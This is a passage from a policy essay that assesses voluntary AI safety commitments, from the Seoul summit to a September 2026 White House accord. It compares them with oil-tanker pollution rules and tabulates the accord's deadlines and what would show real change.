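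The Seoul commitments fit the theory better. Most companies met the specific, dated duty to publish a framework, and hardly any set thresholds that an outsider could check. However, publishing a framework is much easier than limiting what a company may build, so companies may have published because it was easy rather than because the duty was specific.

Oil shipping offers a clearer comparison because the same industry faced two rules about the same pollution. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but Downs and his co-authors recount that tankers kept discharging three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978, governments decided to require separate tanks to keep ballast water from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, but nearly all owners installed them.

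Both rules were specific. Nobody could watch every tanker in mid-ocean, but an inspector in port could easily see whether a ship had the right tanks. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked them, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day. So a specific rule probably won't change behavior unless someone can check compliance and breaking the rule carries a penalty.

The AI data are not enough to determine whether specific promises work better than vague ones. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar companies whose promises are about equally hard to keep but differ in how specific they are. They would also need access to the companies' internal records.

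### What governments did after the declarations

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and several other countries followed. The summit declarations may not have been the cause, because some of these governments were already moving in that direction. Britain had set up the team that became its institute months before Bletchley, and Canada announced money for its institute in April 2024, a month before leaders endorsed such institutes at Seoul. The summits may still have sped governments up or given them something to announce.

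The institutes did make one of the White House commitments easier to keep. Companies had promised to work towards sharing information with governments about risks, but Wang and her co-authors gave credit for this only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements to let the American institute test their models.

In February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or free speech. That June, the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept testing models for threats to national security, but also took on the job of resisting foreign rules the government considered burdensome.

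Neither government broke a promise by doing this, because the leaders at Seoul had supported safety institutes without agreeing on what "safety" meant. The change in Britain took little away from people worried about AI-designed weapons, but people worried about discrimination lost a possible ally. Both groups could support the same institute only until someone had to decide what it should work on.

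The International AI Safety Report has a clearer origin, since governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit. A team led by Yoshua Bengio published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. The report almost certainly would not exist in the same form without the summit. But governments can commission a report and then ignore it, as they largely did in Paris. At the time of the Seoul summit, Bengio said that the companies' voluntary commitments would need regulation to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

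The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, which both came after the Seoul summit, call for frameworks much like those that companies had promised there. The companies' frameworks probably influenced the form of these rules more than the decision to legislate, since lawmakers in both places had started before the summit. EU legislators had reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, and a California senator had introduced SB 1047 three months before Seoul. The frameworks may also have weakened opposition to the rules, because a company that has published one can't easily argue that writing one is impossible.

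The laws seem to have affected companies. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Four of those companies also weakened their pledges to pause, and California's SB 53 doesn't require such pledges. California mostly made the less demanding parts of the Seoul commitments binding.

### The White House accord of 2026

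On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed new commitments with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking by models, to bring in outside assessors, and to have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

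The government's position on binding rules is unclear. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball describes Trump as still opposed to federal legislation, but according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A believable threat of regulation would give the companies more reason to keep their commitments.

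The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The dates make the accord more definite than most earlier promises about AI, and people can check whether several of them are met, whatever they think about the chance of catastrophe. To judge how much the promises change, one has to compare each with what the companies were already doing.

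| Promise | Date | Situation before the accord | A sign of real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Several signatories had safety teams, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI | The team can delay a release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic had promised roughly yearly outside reviews of its procedures; Google, Meta and xAI had promised no independent audit | The auditor publishes findings that the company can't edit |
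| Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | For loss of control, most frameworks offered only research ideas | The timeline has dates specific enough to miss |
| Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Companies set their own thresholds, often in vague terms | An outsider can tell when a model fails |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | OpenAI already had a safety committee that could reverse managers' decisions | The committee overrules managers when it needs to |

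By early February, it should be fairly clear whether the six companies have met these dates. Meeting them would be a modest success. A company can satisfy the second promise by signing a contract on 31 December, and as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The promise about a board meeting is even harder to break, because it only commits companies to "aim" to hold one.

Compliance with the accord would mean more if companies did something new. Forming a safety team could change a lot at xAI but would change nothing at OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon are a rough comparison because they made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord. If they hire similar auditors by the spring, the accord is probably not the main reason the signatories hired theirs. All of these companies may also be preparing for Illinois's yearly audits.

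Wang and her co-authors recommended that companies report publicly on each commitment about six months after making it, which for the accord would be the end of March 2027. The reports would be most useful if they described what each company was doing in September 2026, so readers could see what had changed.

The most convincing success would be an audit that led a company to fix or delay a model it had been about to release. The auditor would find a serious fault, and the company would let the auditor publish it. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and her co-authors examined had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A series of clean audits would be harder to interpret, because the companies might have been careful or the auditors might have checked only the easy things.
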